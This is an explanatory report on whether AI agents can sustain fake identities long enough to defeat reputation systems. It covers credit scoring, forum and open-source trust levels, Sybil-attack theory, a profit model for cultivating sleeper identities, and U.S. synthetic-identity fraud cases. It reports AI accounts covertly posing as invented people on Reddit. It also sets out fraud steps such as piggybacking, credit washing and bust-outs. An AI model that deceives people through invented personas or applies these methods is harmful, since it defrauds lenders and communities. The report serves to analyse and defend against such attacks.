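# Can AI agents grow long-lived fake identities that defeat trust based on history?

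## What is history-based trust, and what would count as defeating it?

History-based trust means granting access, credit or belief to an identity because of its age and past conduct. Banks, online marketplaces, forums and volunteer software projects rely on it because they deal mostly with strangers, and a long clean record is often the only thing they can easily check. AI agents are programs built on language models that can pursue a task over many steps and use tools. If they can keep up the ordinary conduct of invented people for years at low cost, a long record may no longer distinguish an honest stranger from a patient fraudster.

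Suppose a lender, a forum and a software project each meet a stranger with a three-year clean record.

An American lender will probably start with a FICO score, a number that summarizes the stranger's credit report. According to myFICO's *What's in my FICO Scores?*, payment history makes up 35% of the score, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types 10% each. Three years of on-time payments help most with payment history. They help less with length of credit history, which depends on the ages of the oldest and newest accounts and the average age of all accounts. The lender may also ask about income and years in the current job, which the score doesn't include.

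If the forum runs on Discourse software, it promotes people automatically. Under Discourse's published default settings, a newcomer becomes a "member" after visiting on 15 days, reading for an hour, replying in three topics and receiving one "like" from someone else. To become a "regular", a member must have visited on half of the last 100 days, replied in ten topics and received 20 likes, from at least five users and on at least seven days, with no suspension in the past six months. Only the highest level, "leader", requires a decision by the forum's staff.

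Kubernetes, a large open-source project for running software across many machines, has stricter requirements. An older version of its *Community membership* rules requires a new member to be sponsored by two existing reviewers from different companies who have worked closely with that person. After three months and at least 20 substantial pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that the member has written or reviewed, the member can become a reviewer. After another three months and a longer list of reviews, a reviewer can become an approver. In the project's documentation group, only approvers can merge a change into the published website, according to Kubernetes' *Participating in SIG Docs*.

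So a three-year history counts differently in each place. The credit formula keeps rewarding age, but the forum software ignores nearly everything before the last hundred days, and the project's rules would let a well-liked contributor rise from member to approver in six months. A false record could therefore be much less than three years old and still work on the forum or in the project.

### What people infer from a record

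All three institutions draw much the same inferences. The first is that the stranger has put in time and effort. Nobody can visit a forum on fifty separate days in one week, and someone who has visited on that many days is less likely to be a passing cheat. The second is that the stranger has something to lose. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes reputation as a way to impose sanctions as well as to inform: eBay sellers with strong histories can charge higher prices, and an Uber driver whose rating falls too low can lose access to the platform. A good record works like a deposit that its owner forfeits by cheating. The third inference is statistical, since people who have paid their debts for three years mostly go on paying them.

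Each inference has a weak point. Time and effort are evidence of sincerity only while they are a burden to the person spending them. Software that can wait and post in a thousand places at once makes the effort easy, though it cannot make time pass faster. The record protects a lender, as a deposit would, only while it is worth more to its owner than the proceeds of one large fraud. Predicting future conduct from past conduct assumes an honest history, so it fails when somebody has chosen the past conduct because it would look good later.

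Hu and colleagues go further, arguing that language model agents reliably meet none of the eight conditions a reputation system needs. These include a persistent identity, continuing behaviour, sanctions that hurt and new identities that take money or effort to create. An operator can swap the model behind an agent, rewrite its instructions, erase its memory or copy it. They conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to agents. But they discuss agents that present themselves as agents. When an agent poses as a human, the person or organisation operating it still suffers from losing an account that took three years to build. New identities also take almost no money or effort to create on many websites, but considerably more at a bank. A serious part of the argument still holds, because the counterparty falsely believes that one person with one body and one future earned the record.

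### Four kinds of record

Records differ in what they consist of, and so in what a forger would have to supply.

Age, the time since a starting date, is the simplest kind of history. More computing power can't speed it up, but it accumulates even when the owner does nothing, so few systems rely on it alone. Kubernetes removes members who have contributed nothing for 18 months, and FICO considers how long it has been since a borrower used certain accounts.

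Activity is what the identity has done, such as days visited, posts read and written, and code submitted. Language models affect this part of a history most directly, because they are built to produce plausible text and code. Some activity requirements are already low. Discourse gives its first promotion for opening five topics and reading 30 posts over ten minutes. Its *Default changes for trust level 3 requirements* describes a plan to lower the maximum number of posts a user can be required to read to become a regular from 20,000 to 2,000, so that people on very busy forums can qualify. The change is reasonable for honest users, and it illustrates the pressure to lower such thresholds, since any requirement that hinders impostors also hinders newcomers.

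Transactions are transfers of money or goods, such as loan repayments, sales and deliveries. Building a transaction history ties up capital and normally requires another party to trade with.

Endorsements are other people's judgements, such as likes, ratings, references and sponsorships. Their value depends on how independent the endorsers are, but many systems count endorsers without establishing that they are independent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that deal with one another across company boundaries, describes a single agent that registers many identities, which vouch for one another and build clean histories. Another agent checking the reputation pool then finds what appears to be a well-reviewed partner with many separate backers. The framework calls this failure inherent to the design because the system measures trust by the number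 of endorsers. Discourse's five-user rule stops two friends from trading likes, but the five accounts may not belong to five people. The Kubernetes rule that sponsors must know the candidate's work and come from different companies is much harder to satisfy with invented colleagues, but it requires a good deal of human attention.

Many real records are mixtures. A seller's rating, for instance, is an endorsement that rests on a transaction.

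### The life of a false identity

A synthetic identity matches no real person and may be wholly invented or a mix of real and made-up details. The term comes from finance. The Federal Reserve's *Defining Synthetic Identity Fraud* (2021), the work of a focus group of 12 fraud experts, defines the crime as combining personal information to "fabricate a person or entity" for dishonest gain. It separates primary elements, such as a name, date of birth and Social Security number, from supporting ones, such as an email address or phone number, which cannot establish an identity by themselves. Most forums and code-hosting sites ask only for supporting elements, so this report uses the term more broadly than banks do.

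The persona is what the identity presents to others: its name, biography, style and remembered past. Cultivation means keeping the identity active and well behaved so that its record grows. An identity that is still being cultivated and has not yet been exploited is a sleeper. The operator may eventually carry out a bust-out, using up all the trust the identity has earned in one burst and then abandoning it. In lending, that means borrowing to the limit and disappearing. Diarmuid Thoma writes in About-Fraud's *Entering the Era of Non-Human Consumers* (2026) that fraud rings increasingly let synthetic identities age, opening accounts gradually and making small transactions. Thoma gives no figures and works for a company that sells identity data to fraud teams, but the pattern fits these definitions.

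A synthetic identity need not end in a bust-out. The Federal Reserve's list of common uses includes "fraud for living", in which people who cannot or will not use their own details get a job, a flat or a bank account under a synthetic identity and intend to pay their bills. Such an identity may behave perfectly for decades, so its record predicts its conduct well despite being false. This suggests that the harm depends less on the identity being invented than on what its operator can do with it, and on how many others like it the operator can use.

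In a Sybil attack, one operator poses as many independent participants. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that in peer-to-peer networks without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible, except under assumptions about equal resources and coordination that Douceur considered extreme and unrealistic. A swarm is many AI agents, each able to act and remember, that work toward a common end. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines malicious swarms more narrowly, as agents that keep persistent identities and memories, coordinate while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. A swarm is one means of carrying out a Sybil attack, but people can also do it themselves with spreadsheets and a set of phones.

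How long an operator can keep this up depends on upkeep cost and closure rate. Upkeep cost is what it costs per month to keep one identity active and consistent. Closure rate is the chance per month of losing that identity to detection, a ban or anything else.

Defenders have two broad resources, link analysis and anchors. Link analysis means looking for identities under common control through the devices, addresses, money flows or behaviour they share. An anchor ties an identity to something scarce outside its record, such as a body, a government register or locked money. The "know your customer" (KYC) identity checks that financial firms must make are meant to supply an anchor when a customer opens an account. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes another anchor, which binds each software agent to a human principal so that others can see when several agents belong to one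 person. Douceur's central authority does the same for a whole network.

### Grown, stolen and bought identities

An operator who wants an old, trusted identity can also steal one or buy one, and each route leaves a different weakness.

A stolen identity has a real owner, whose earlier conduct was genuine. The owner may notice the theft, complain and recover the account, so the thief usually has to work fast. A bought identity was sold willingly, either by an ordinary user or by someone who raises accounts for sale, so no owner complains. But the handover can leave a visible break in devices, location, habits or style, and the seller may know more about the account than the buyer wants.

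A grown identity has the same operator from its first day, so there is no handover. Often there is also no victim to report it, although a synthetic identity that uses a real person's Social Security number may eventually cause problems for that person. The operator has to maintain the account month after month and may lose it before it has earned anything.

This difference matters for defence because many familiar safeguards protect against theft. Kubernetes requires its members to use two-factor authentication, which makes it harder for an outsider to seize a member's account. It does nothing about a member who was fake from the start, because that member's operator legitimately holds both factors. Watching for sudden changes in behaviour is also useless against a sleeper until the day of the bust-out. We can still learn about grown accounts from stolen and bought ones, mainly from their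 prices. If old accounts sell cheaply, somebody can probably produce them cheaply.

### When a system counts as defeated

A useful standard is that a system based on history is defeated when one operator can profit from holding many trusted identities, even after losses to detection. One successful impostor is not enough, because every such system admits some liars.

This idea has a precedent in research on Sybil attacks. In *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack*, Margolin and Levine accept that such attacks are often impossible to prevent and ask when they are profitable. They derive a critical value for each application and attacker's goal. An attack is profitable only if the value of the goal divided by the cost of identities exceeds that critical value. A system can therefore be vulnerable in Douceur's sense but safe in practice, because attacking it would lose money.

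"Trusted" in this test means that the identity has reached the level at which the system gives it something of value, so ten thousand newly registered accounts that can barely post do not qualify. The same forum may therefore fail the test at its "member" level, which requires 15 days of visits, and pass it at its "leader" level, which requires a decision by staff. When an identity is detected, the operator loses the account, the months already spent on it, any money frozen inside it and, where link analysis works, all the other identities linked to it. An operator with a hundred accounts is much better off if each faces a small, separate risk than if all hundred can be lost at once.

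The word "many" leaves out attacks that need only one identity. In a software project, one approver can do great damage, and an intelligence service might gladly spend years and a large budget to gain that position. By this test, such an intrusion is a breach but not a defeat, unless the operator could repeat it at a profit. It may still do more harm than the wholesale defeat of a forum's trust levels. The yield need not be money. If the operator wants influence or access, the yield is the amount they would willingly have paid for the result, which outsiders can only estimate.

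### The state of the evidence

No published study has run AI agents as invented people for years and measured how many survived, what they cost and what trust they earned. The nearest field test lasted four months. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran 34 AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that remained in the released archive and found that 43% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or a past experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the invented speakers included a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter.

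The accounts earned real endorsements from users in the form of "deltas", which the forum uses to mark comments that changed somebody's mind. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 per account. Yet Reddit's automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users, according to a repost of the 404 Media article. The experiment measured persuasion, and its operators were not trying to build lasting records, so neither figure applies directly to a patient operator who is.

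The evidence on swarms is even thinner. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to embed themselves in communities over long periods, but they present this as a capability that swarms could have, and they separate documented trends from projections. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) judged that the components, including memory and consistent personas, were already emerging, but that nobody had yet proved that fully autonomous swarms were in wide use. That absence of proof deserves some caution, because a sleeper by definition still behaves normally, so counts of detected fakes leave out the identities that are being cultivated successfully.

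## When does it pay to grow a false record?

An operator who grows false records spends money and effort for months or years, loses some identities, and profits only from those that last until the bust-out. Computer scientists and economists worked out much of the relevant theory in the early 2000s, when a convincing fake account still needed a person to type its messages. Their results explain why open systems make newcomers wait for trust. With some added arithmetic, they also indicate when growing a false record is profitable.

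### How many people can one operator pretend to be?

Douceur's 2002 paper on Sybil attacks opens with Judith Donath's remark that some people think only "time and energy" limit how many personas someone can have online. The paper then defines the limit more exactly for computers on a network. Without a trusted authority, a stranger can prove that two names belong to two machines only by doing something that one machine could not do, such as solving two hard puzzles within a short time. Because this test measures resources, an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest machine that the network admits can pass as ten machines. If the network tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same equipment for each test and pass as any number of machines.

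Letting members vouch for newcomers makes the problem worse. If q members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who controls q false members can admit any number of others. Even an attacker with one weak machine can get false identities accepted by presenting a different name to each group of q honest members, provided the groups don't all check at the same time. In a network of 1,000 honest machines where each newcomer needs ten vouchers, the attacker can gain 100 identities this way.

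To rule all this out, participants would need nearly equal resources, all of them would have to test each other at the same time, and the required number of vouchers would have to exceed the number of dishonest participants in the whole system. Douceur thought a large network of computers could not realistically meet these conditions. People's resources are more equal than computers', because everyone has the same 24 hours a day. Forum rules that demanded visits, reading and conversation therefore gave members roughly equal resources without anyone having to enforce it. Agents remove this equality, because the amount of attention an operator can supply now depends on a computing budget.

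Douceur warned about hidden dependencies of this kind. One storage system identified machines partly by their internet addresses, so it depended on whoever allocated those addresses. A privacy feature proposed for the next generation of addresses would have weakened this safeguard, although the feature had nothing to do with storage. Forums similarly depended on the human labour needed to grow a false record.

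Requiring identities to stay active month after month has one advantage over a quick test, because the operator must maintain all of them at the same time. The requirement resembles the disk check in Douceur's observation that an attacker can free a processor after each puzzle, but cannot free disk space that the network keeps checking.

Still, an identity that passes a test of endurance may misbehave afterwards. *SybilGuard* (Yu, 2008) gives the example of a network whose members store one another's backups. A false member can store data faithfully at first and later throw it away, and the harm far outweighs the benefit of the earlier storage.

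### Why newcomers have to pay dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a simpler trick: cheating under one name and coming back under another. In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Players can see the full history of the name they are facing, but not who is behind it. In each period, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players.

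With permanent names, cooperation is easy to sustain because players can punish whoever broke the rules in the last round. With free names, a player can cheat, take the payoff of 2, and return as a newcomer. The community could threaten to stop cooperating after a single offence, but then one malicious member or one accidental mistake would end cooperation for everyone. Treating newcomers badly can sustain cooperation despite such incidents. When a newcomer meets a veteran, the newcomer must cooperate while the veteran is allowed to cheat, at least some of the time. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". It deters veterans from cheating when they aren't allowed to, because those who do must start again and be treated as newcomers.

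Dues waste some of the gains from cooperation. If a share α of players leaves each period, the average payoff in a large population with rare mistakes is about 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 under full cooperation. With 10% leaving each period, the average is about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better, so a community with free names cannot avoid some distrust of strangers. Their example is an online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies, whose members discovered that a supposed 15-year-old had deceived them for months. Members agreed to provide information so a coordinator could verify that they were such parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

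Dues may deter cultivation less well than the model suggests, because the model makes two simplifying assumptions. First, the stakes never change, so a veteran gains only one extra unit by cheating, and modest dues cancel that gain. But a lender may raise the credit limit as the record grows, until the final theft is worth many times the borrower's dues. Second, the basic model assumes that dues hurt everybody equally. Friedman and Resnick drop this assumption when they discuss cash entry fees. If a dollar matters a hundred times more to poor players than to rich ones, a fee high enough to stop the rich from cheating will keep the poor out. The same applies to time. The operator of a swarm has many hours to spare, so a forum that asks newcomers for more days and more posts may drive away ordinary people before it seriously hinders the operator.

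Friedman and Resnick's solution is an anchor. An intermediary issues each person at most one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each community, and members cheat anyone without one. The intermediary need not learn who uses which name, because it can sign an identifier without seeing it. In the model, this restores nearly full cooperation without excluding the poor. But the intermediary must already be able to verify that each applicant is a real, separate person, which is the job of Douceur's central authority.

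### When false identities vouch for one another

Many systems turn endorsements into a score. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of endorsements, so relabelling the accounts makes no difference. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005), Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric score can resist Sybil attacks. In the lecture notes *Network Economics* (2016), Loiseau gives the example of PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them. He adds that the impossibility holds even if the attacker can create only one extra identity.

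An example with four accounts shows why symmetry is a problem. Ann and Ben are honest. Ann has traded with Ben and endorses him with a weight of 10. An operator then creates Cal and Dee and has Cal endorse Dee with a weight of 10. Swapping Ann with Cal and Ben with Dee leaves the pattern of endorsements unchanged, so a symmetric score has to give Dee the same result as Ben, even though nobody outside the operator's control has dealt with Dee. In a larger community, the operator could copy the entire network of endorsements around the community's most trusted member.

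Flow-based scores avoid this by measuring trust from a chosen starting point. Suppose we start from Ann and treat each endorsement as a pipe, with its weight as the capacity. An account's score is the largest flow that can reach it from Ann. Ben scores 10. Dee scores zero, because no pipe connects the honest pair to the false one. The operator now needs a genuine endorsement, so Cal does Ben a small favour and Ben endorses Cal with a weight of 2. Cal then scores 2, and so does Dee, because everything that reaches Dee must pass through the pipe from Ben to Cal. Dee's score would stay at 2 even if Cal raised the weight of Dee's endorsement from 10 to a million.

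This limits the score of each false identity but not the group's total. If Cal endorses a hundred new accounts, every one of them scores 2. If a score of 2 is enough for a small loan, the operator can get a hundred loans from one favour. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares the profit of the whole group with the honest work the operator put in. It calls an attack strongly beneficial if it yields a profit without any work, or if the ratio of profit to work grows without limit as the operator adds identities. By this measure, maximum flow remains open to attack. The group's profit is a better measure here than the score of any one account, because an operator cares about the total.

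Loiseau says maximum flow does not also protect rankings, while Stannat and colleagues say it does. A small example supports Loiseau. Suppose an honest rival receives 2 units through Cal and 1 unit by another route, for a score of 3, and ranks above Cal. If Cal stops endorsing the rival, the rival's score drops to 1 and Cal ranks higher. According to Loiseau's notes, a different algorithm, PathRank, resists both kinds of manipulation. It considers only the best single path from the starting point, so withdrawing an endorsement cannot harm anyone who ranked higher.

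Someone must also choose the starting point, and honest strangers with no connection to it will score as badly as Dee did at first. EigenTrust, an older system for combining ratings in peer-to-peer networks, relies on participants who are trusted in advance. It also assumes fairly stable identities, as Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, but AI agents need not have them.

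None of these scores would stop Cal from dealing honestly with people like Ben for three years and collecting their endorsements. A patient operator may do this if the resulting reputation is valuable enough.

### What an established name is worth

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) measured how much a good record is worth to a seller. One of the researchers, John Swanson, was an established dealer in vintage postcards with a net eBay feedback score above 2,000. He opened seven new seller accounts and prepared 200 pairs of closely matched lots. He listed one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established name and the other under a new account. The two lots went on sale in different weeks so that buyers wouldn't notice the experiment.

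The established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. Taking unsold lots into account, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller, or about $1.20 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. The 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 19%, and a different treatment of lots that sold at the minimum bid puts the estimate near 20%. Part of the premium may reflect buyers' private experience with the dealer and not the public record, because people who had previously left feedback for the established account made up 24% of its bidders, counted lot by lot, compared with 11% for the new accounts.

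An 8% premium gives honest sellers a reason to protect their names, but it is small compared with what a seller could take in a bust-out. eBay buyers at the time normally paid before the seller shipped anything, so a seller who kept one month's payments and sent nothing would have gained roughly as much as a good name added to prices in a year. The premium can deter someone who hopes to trade for another decade, but an operator who always meant to leave has much less to lose. Resnick and colleagues did not estimate the profits from cheating, so their experiment can't show whether the premium was large enough to prevent it.

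### The cultivation condition

Suppose an operator pays c0 to set up an identity and c a month to maintain it. Each month, the identity has a probability h of being closed. If it survives T months, the operator carries out the bust-out and collects V.

The identity survives one month with probability 1 − h and all T months with probability (1 − h)^T. The operator pays for the first month with certainty, for the second only if the identity survived the first, and so on. Added up, the expected upkeep bill is c[1 − (1 − h)^T]/h. Expected profit is therefore:

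(1 − h)^T V − c0 − c[1 − (1 − h)^T]/h

Cultivation pays when this is greater than zero. We can call this the cultivation condition.

Suppose a fake identity costs $100 to set up and needs 36 months of upkeep before it yields $15,000. Upkeep might cost $200 a month if a person spends several hours on it, or $10 a month if an agent does it. All these figures are illustrative, although the $15,000 is close to an industry estimate of what American lenders lose on an average synthetic borrower.

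| Monthly closure rate | Identities alive after 36 months | Expected profit with $200 upkeep | Expected profit with $10 upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | $4,270 | $10,040 |
| 3% | 33% | $470 | $4,690 |
| 5% | 16% | −$1,100 | $2,100 |
| 10% | 2% | −$1,720 | $140 |

At a closure rate of 3%, cheap labour turns a marginal business into a good one. With $200 upkeep, the operator spends about $4,440 on upkeep for each identity started, including those closed early, which is nearly all of the expected $5,010 payoff. With $10 upkeep, the operator spends only about $220. Cheap labour also raises the closure rate at which the operator breaks even, from about 3.4% to about 11.5%.

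But even free labour wouldn't make up for a high closure rate. At a rate of 10%, only one identity in 44 reaches the bust-out, and cutting upkeep from $10 to nothing raises the expected profit from $140 to about $240. Agents can nearly eliminate upkeep, but the result still depends on the closure rate and the payoff.

Using agents to cut upkeep may also raise the closure rate, if agents make more mistakes than people or leave more traces in common. In this example, an operator who pays $10 a month for agents still comes out ahead of one who pays $200 a month for people with a 3% closure rate, as long as the agents' closure rate stays below about 8%.

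The payoff an operator needs varies greatly between systems. With the same set-up cost and $10 upkeep, an identity must yield about $960 to break even at a 3% closure rate, and about $8,800 at 10%. Few forum accounts are worth that much, but a forum account may also cost far less to run. If set-up costs $1 and upkeep 50 cents a month, the break-even payoffs fall to about $36 and $260. Some identities have a negative upkeep cost, such as a false seller who ships real goods at a profit.

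The formula ignores the risk of prison and the interest on money spent years before the payoff. It also assumes a constant closure rate. If most false identities are closed in their first weeks, the operator wastes less on their upkeep, and the survivors face a lower closure rate than the average.

### When to stop waiting

So far the operator has had to wait 36 months, but many records become useful sooner. Each month, an operator with a trusted identity can take the current payoff or pay for another month in the hope of a larger one. Even if upkeep is free, waiting makes sense only if the payoff grows fast enough to make up for the chance of closure. With a 3% chance of closure each month, the payoff has to grow by about 44% a year. With a 10% chance, it has to grow to about three and a half times its size every year.

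When fake identities are often closed, cashing in early can be much more profitable than waiting. Suppose the payoff grows in a straight line from zero to $15,000 over 36 months. With a 10% monthly closure rate and $10 monthly upkeep, the best time to cash in is after about nine months, when the payoff is $3,750 and 39% of identities are still alive. Expected profit is then about $1,290, compared with $140 for an operator who waits three years. At a 3% closure rate, the best time is 32 months. Better detection may therefore lead operators to cash in sooner and steal less, rather than stop. A system can prevent early exits by giving nothing valuable to anyone before the third year, but honest newcomers would have to wait as well.

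The value of a real record rarely grows in proportion to its length. In the eBay experiment, the new accounts collected between 5 and 17 positive ratings, and Resnick and colleagues found no sign that these ratings raised the prices the accounts received. They also report that Livingston's 2002 study of golf-club auctions found benefits from positive feedback, but with severely decreasing returns. Once another year of good conduct adds little value, an operator has no reason to delay using a sleeper identity.

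Some newer systems deliberately limit the value of age. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service through which AI agents rate tools, data sources and one another. Each rating loses half its weight every three days. After two weeks of one perfect rating a day, an agent would have about 96% of the evidence it could ever accumulate at that rate, so a three-year record is worth hardly more than a two-week one. This removes the reason to cultivate a false identity for years, but it also lets a false identity earn nearly full trust with only two weeks of good behaviour.

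In simulations, Cairn's scoring flagged 95% of agents that behaved well for a time and then turned bad. It needed bad ratings, which arrive only after someone has been harmed. That works against an agent that gives many wrong answers, but may be too late against one that takes everything in a single transaction. The scores also became unreliable once most raters were dishonest, which is a serious weakness wherever identities are easy to create.

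### When one detection exposes the whole group

An operator with a hundred identities can multiply the formula by a hundred only if each identity's risk is independent of the others. The operator can then count on an average result. At a 3% closure rate, about 33 of the hundred will survive for three years, and the losses are an ordinary business expense.

Suppose the identities are so closely linked that catching one exposes them all. With two identities, both must avoid detection for 36 months, and the chance of success falls from 33% to 11%. The expected payoff from the pair is about $3,350, less than the $5,010 from a single identity. With ten, the chance of reaching the bust-out is about one in 58,000. A second linked identity raises the expected payoff only if one alone would have a better than even chance of surviving, which over 36 months requires a closure rate below about 1.9%.

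Even weak links between identities matter if the group is large. Suppose an operator runs 100 identities, each with a 3% chance a month of being caught by itself, and each detection has a 1% chance of exposing any other given identity. While the group is at full size, the links raise each identity's closure rate from 3% a month to almost 6%. The operator can split the identities into smaller groups with nothing in common, but that raises both set-up and upkeep costs.

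A shared risk doesn't always multiply in this way. A platform might introduce a new check that catches either all of an operator's identities or none. If the chance of losing them all is 3% a month, however many there are, the average profit per identity stays the same, but the operator has a one-in-three chance of cashing in every identity and otherwise loses them all. That might be unacceptable to a criminal who needs steady income but acceptable to a government that wants one large success.

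## How have criminals grown fake borrowers?

Criminals in the United States were inventing borrowers before most people had computers, so consumer credit is the best place to compare the cultivation condition with real events. Lenders offer more money as a borrower's credit record grows, which gives a fraudster a reason to wait. Court records describe one large operation in some detail.

### From a refused application to a bust-out

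The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) divides the fraud into five steps and illustrates the first with Sam, an invented 30-year-old copywriter who is married with two children. His name, date of birth and documents are fictitious, his Social Security number belongs to a five-year-old, and his mail goes to a P.O. box. Fraudsters prefer the numbers of children, homeless people and the elderly, who rarely check their credit reports. Some use a number that the government hasn't issued yet.

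Sam then applies for credit. The lender requests his report from a credit bureau, a company that compiles borrowing histories. The bureau has nothing on him, so the lender will probably turn him down. But the bureau assumes the inquiry is about a new borrower and opens a file in Sam's name, which the next lender will find. The bureau also presumes that the first person to use a Social Security number is its rightful owner. If the child applies for a student loan at 18, they will have to prove that Sam is the impostor.

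The criminal keeps applying for credit in Sam's name until a lender accepts, sometimes one that specialises in risky borrowers. The criminal then makes small purchases and repays them on time, Sam's credit limit rises, and other lenders accept him. Once his score is high enough, a bank may even send him a pre-approved offer. This stage can last months or years.

The fourth step, called piggybacking, shortens the wait. An American cardholder can add someone else to an account as an "authorised user", as parents often do for their children. In many cases the new user's credit file then takes on the account's whole history, according to the Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019). Fraudsters pay strangers with good credit to add a synthetic identity to their accounts, or add it to the account of another synthetic identity that already has a good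 record. ID Analytics, a fraud-detection company, estimated that nearly half of synthetic identities used piggybacking.

Piggybacking weakens the main protection that age is supposed to give, because a cardholder can lend the history of a ten-year-old account to an identity invented last winter. One well-established fake identity can also help build many others, much as false members vouch for newcomers in Douceur's networks. But piggybacking leaves a pattern that link analysis can pick up, because dozens of authorised users on one card look suspicious when they have no surname or city in common.

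The last step is the bust-out. Some operators collect twice on the same credit line, for example by claiming that an identity thief made the purchases so that the lender cancels the charges. The lender's collections team then can't find Sam, because Sam isn't a real person.

An operator may be able to reuse Sam after a bust-out. If the lender records the loss as an ordinary bad debt, the credit bureaus delete it after seven years. A faster method is "credit washing", in which the operator disputes the debt as fraud to keep it out of Sam's credit score. The cultivation condition includes only one payout per identity, so it understates the profit from any identity that an operator can clean and reuse.

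Nobody knows how common this is. TransUnion, a credit bureau that also sells fraud detection, reports in *The Impersonation Epidemic Drives Costly Fraud Attacks* (2026) that written-off debts hidden from American credit scores in this general way rose from $24.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $31.1 billion a year later. Lenders requested most of these removals, but the debts removed at consumers' request rose from $923 million to $2.2 billion. Both totals include debts that thieves ran up in the names of real victims, who have every right to have them removed.

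### Borrowers who still pay their bills

Lenders have trouble telling sleepers from good customers. In its October 2019 paper on detection, the Federal Reserve cited a TransUnion finding that lenders had written off as unpaid fewer than 30% of the likely synthetic accounts in an average loan portfolio. The rest were behaving like ordinary customers' accounts at the time.

This is the best available evidence that large numbers of sleepers existed, but it doesn't give us a survival rate, because we can't calculate how many accounts the lenders closed each month without knowing how old the accounts were. Some of the 70% may belong to people committing "fraud for living", who never intended to default, and others to real people using their own identities. The Federal Reserve gives a 40-year-old with a six-month credit file as an example of a suspicious applicant, but notes that immigrants and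 people who have recently left prison can look the same. A lender that closed every suspected account would lose some honest customers, along with the fees from sleepers that might not bust out for years.

Older fraud models did badly at the application stage as well. ID Analytics estimated that traditional models failed to flag 85% to 95% of the applicants it had identified as likely synthetic identities. Those models were designed to catch thieves who impersonate real people and act quickly, so a patient borrower who impersonated no one showed few of the signs they could detect. But the estimate is from 2019 or earlier, and it compares one company's detector with older products. It doesn't measure the share of all synthetic identities that escaped detection, because ID Analytics could count only those it had found.

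More recent evidence suggests that a good credit score still offers limited protection. A TransUnion release carried by Barchart examined loans made between March and September 2023 and found that, two years later, average fraud losses were 21 times as high on auto loans as on credit cards. It also reported elevated losses among borrowers whose scores put them in the safer groups, which TransUnion blamed on synthetic identities and credit washing. We would expect this pattern if fraudsters were cultivating good scores, but the release does not separate borrowers who spent years building a good record from those who used credit washing to clean up a bad one.

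### Seven thousand borrowers in New Jersey

In February 2013, federal prosecutors charged 18 people with running a credit card "bust out" scheme, as the indictment in *United States of America v. Babar Qureshi* called it. The ring had invented more than 7,000 people and obtained over 25,000 credit cards in their names. Confirmed losses exceeded $200 million, according to *Eighteen People Charged in International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, 2013). The Federal Reserve says some experts suspected the total was close to $1 billion.

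Accounts differ on how long the scheme lasted. Prosecutors said at the time that it began in 2007 or earlier, according to American Banker's *Credit Card Crime Ring Stole $200 Million, Prosecutors Say*. The Federal Reserve says the ring built its network over ten years, across 28 states and eight countries. Even the shorter period, about six years, is far longer than any published test of AI personas.

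Prosecutors described three stages: "make up" an identity, "pump up" its credit and "run up" large loans. To pump up the credit, the conspirators obtained cards with low limits, made small purchases and paid the bills regularly. They also placed classified ads offering to pay consumers to add authorised users to their accounts. The consumers didn't know that those users were invented.

Much of the history was false, however. The ring set up about 80 sham companies, and some of them gave the credit bureaus information about invented customers and employees. They reported debts as paid off when nobody had paid them, and backdated accounts to make new customers look like old ones. Other conspirators sold ready-made credit lines to add to the files of false identities. A credit file's age was therefore only as reliable as the companies that the bureaus allowed to report on it. The ring waited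 only when it could not forge the history, so the case is stronger evidence that lenders will trust a false record than that criminals will spend years growing one.

The operation still took a lot of work. The conspirators maintained more than 1,800 addresses to receive post, roughly one for every four identities. They had to obtain card terminals for the sham companies, charge purchases that never took place and move the money through bank accounts. Several jewellers in Jersey City ran false sales through their own terminals for a share of the proceeds. When payment processors closed a terminal for fraud, the ring formed another company and applied for a new terminal.

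No public record shows how many hours this took. The courts sentenced 22 defendants, the last of them in January 2018 (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, *Two Men Sentenced To Prison In International $200 Million Credit Card Fraud*). That is about 320 identities per defendant, but each person involved must have handled fewer on average, because prosecutors said they had charged only the top operators.

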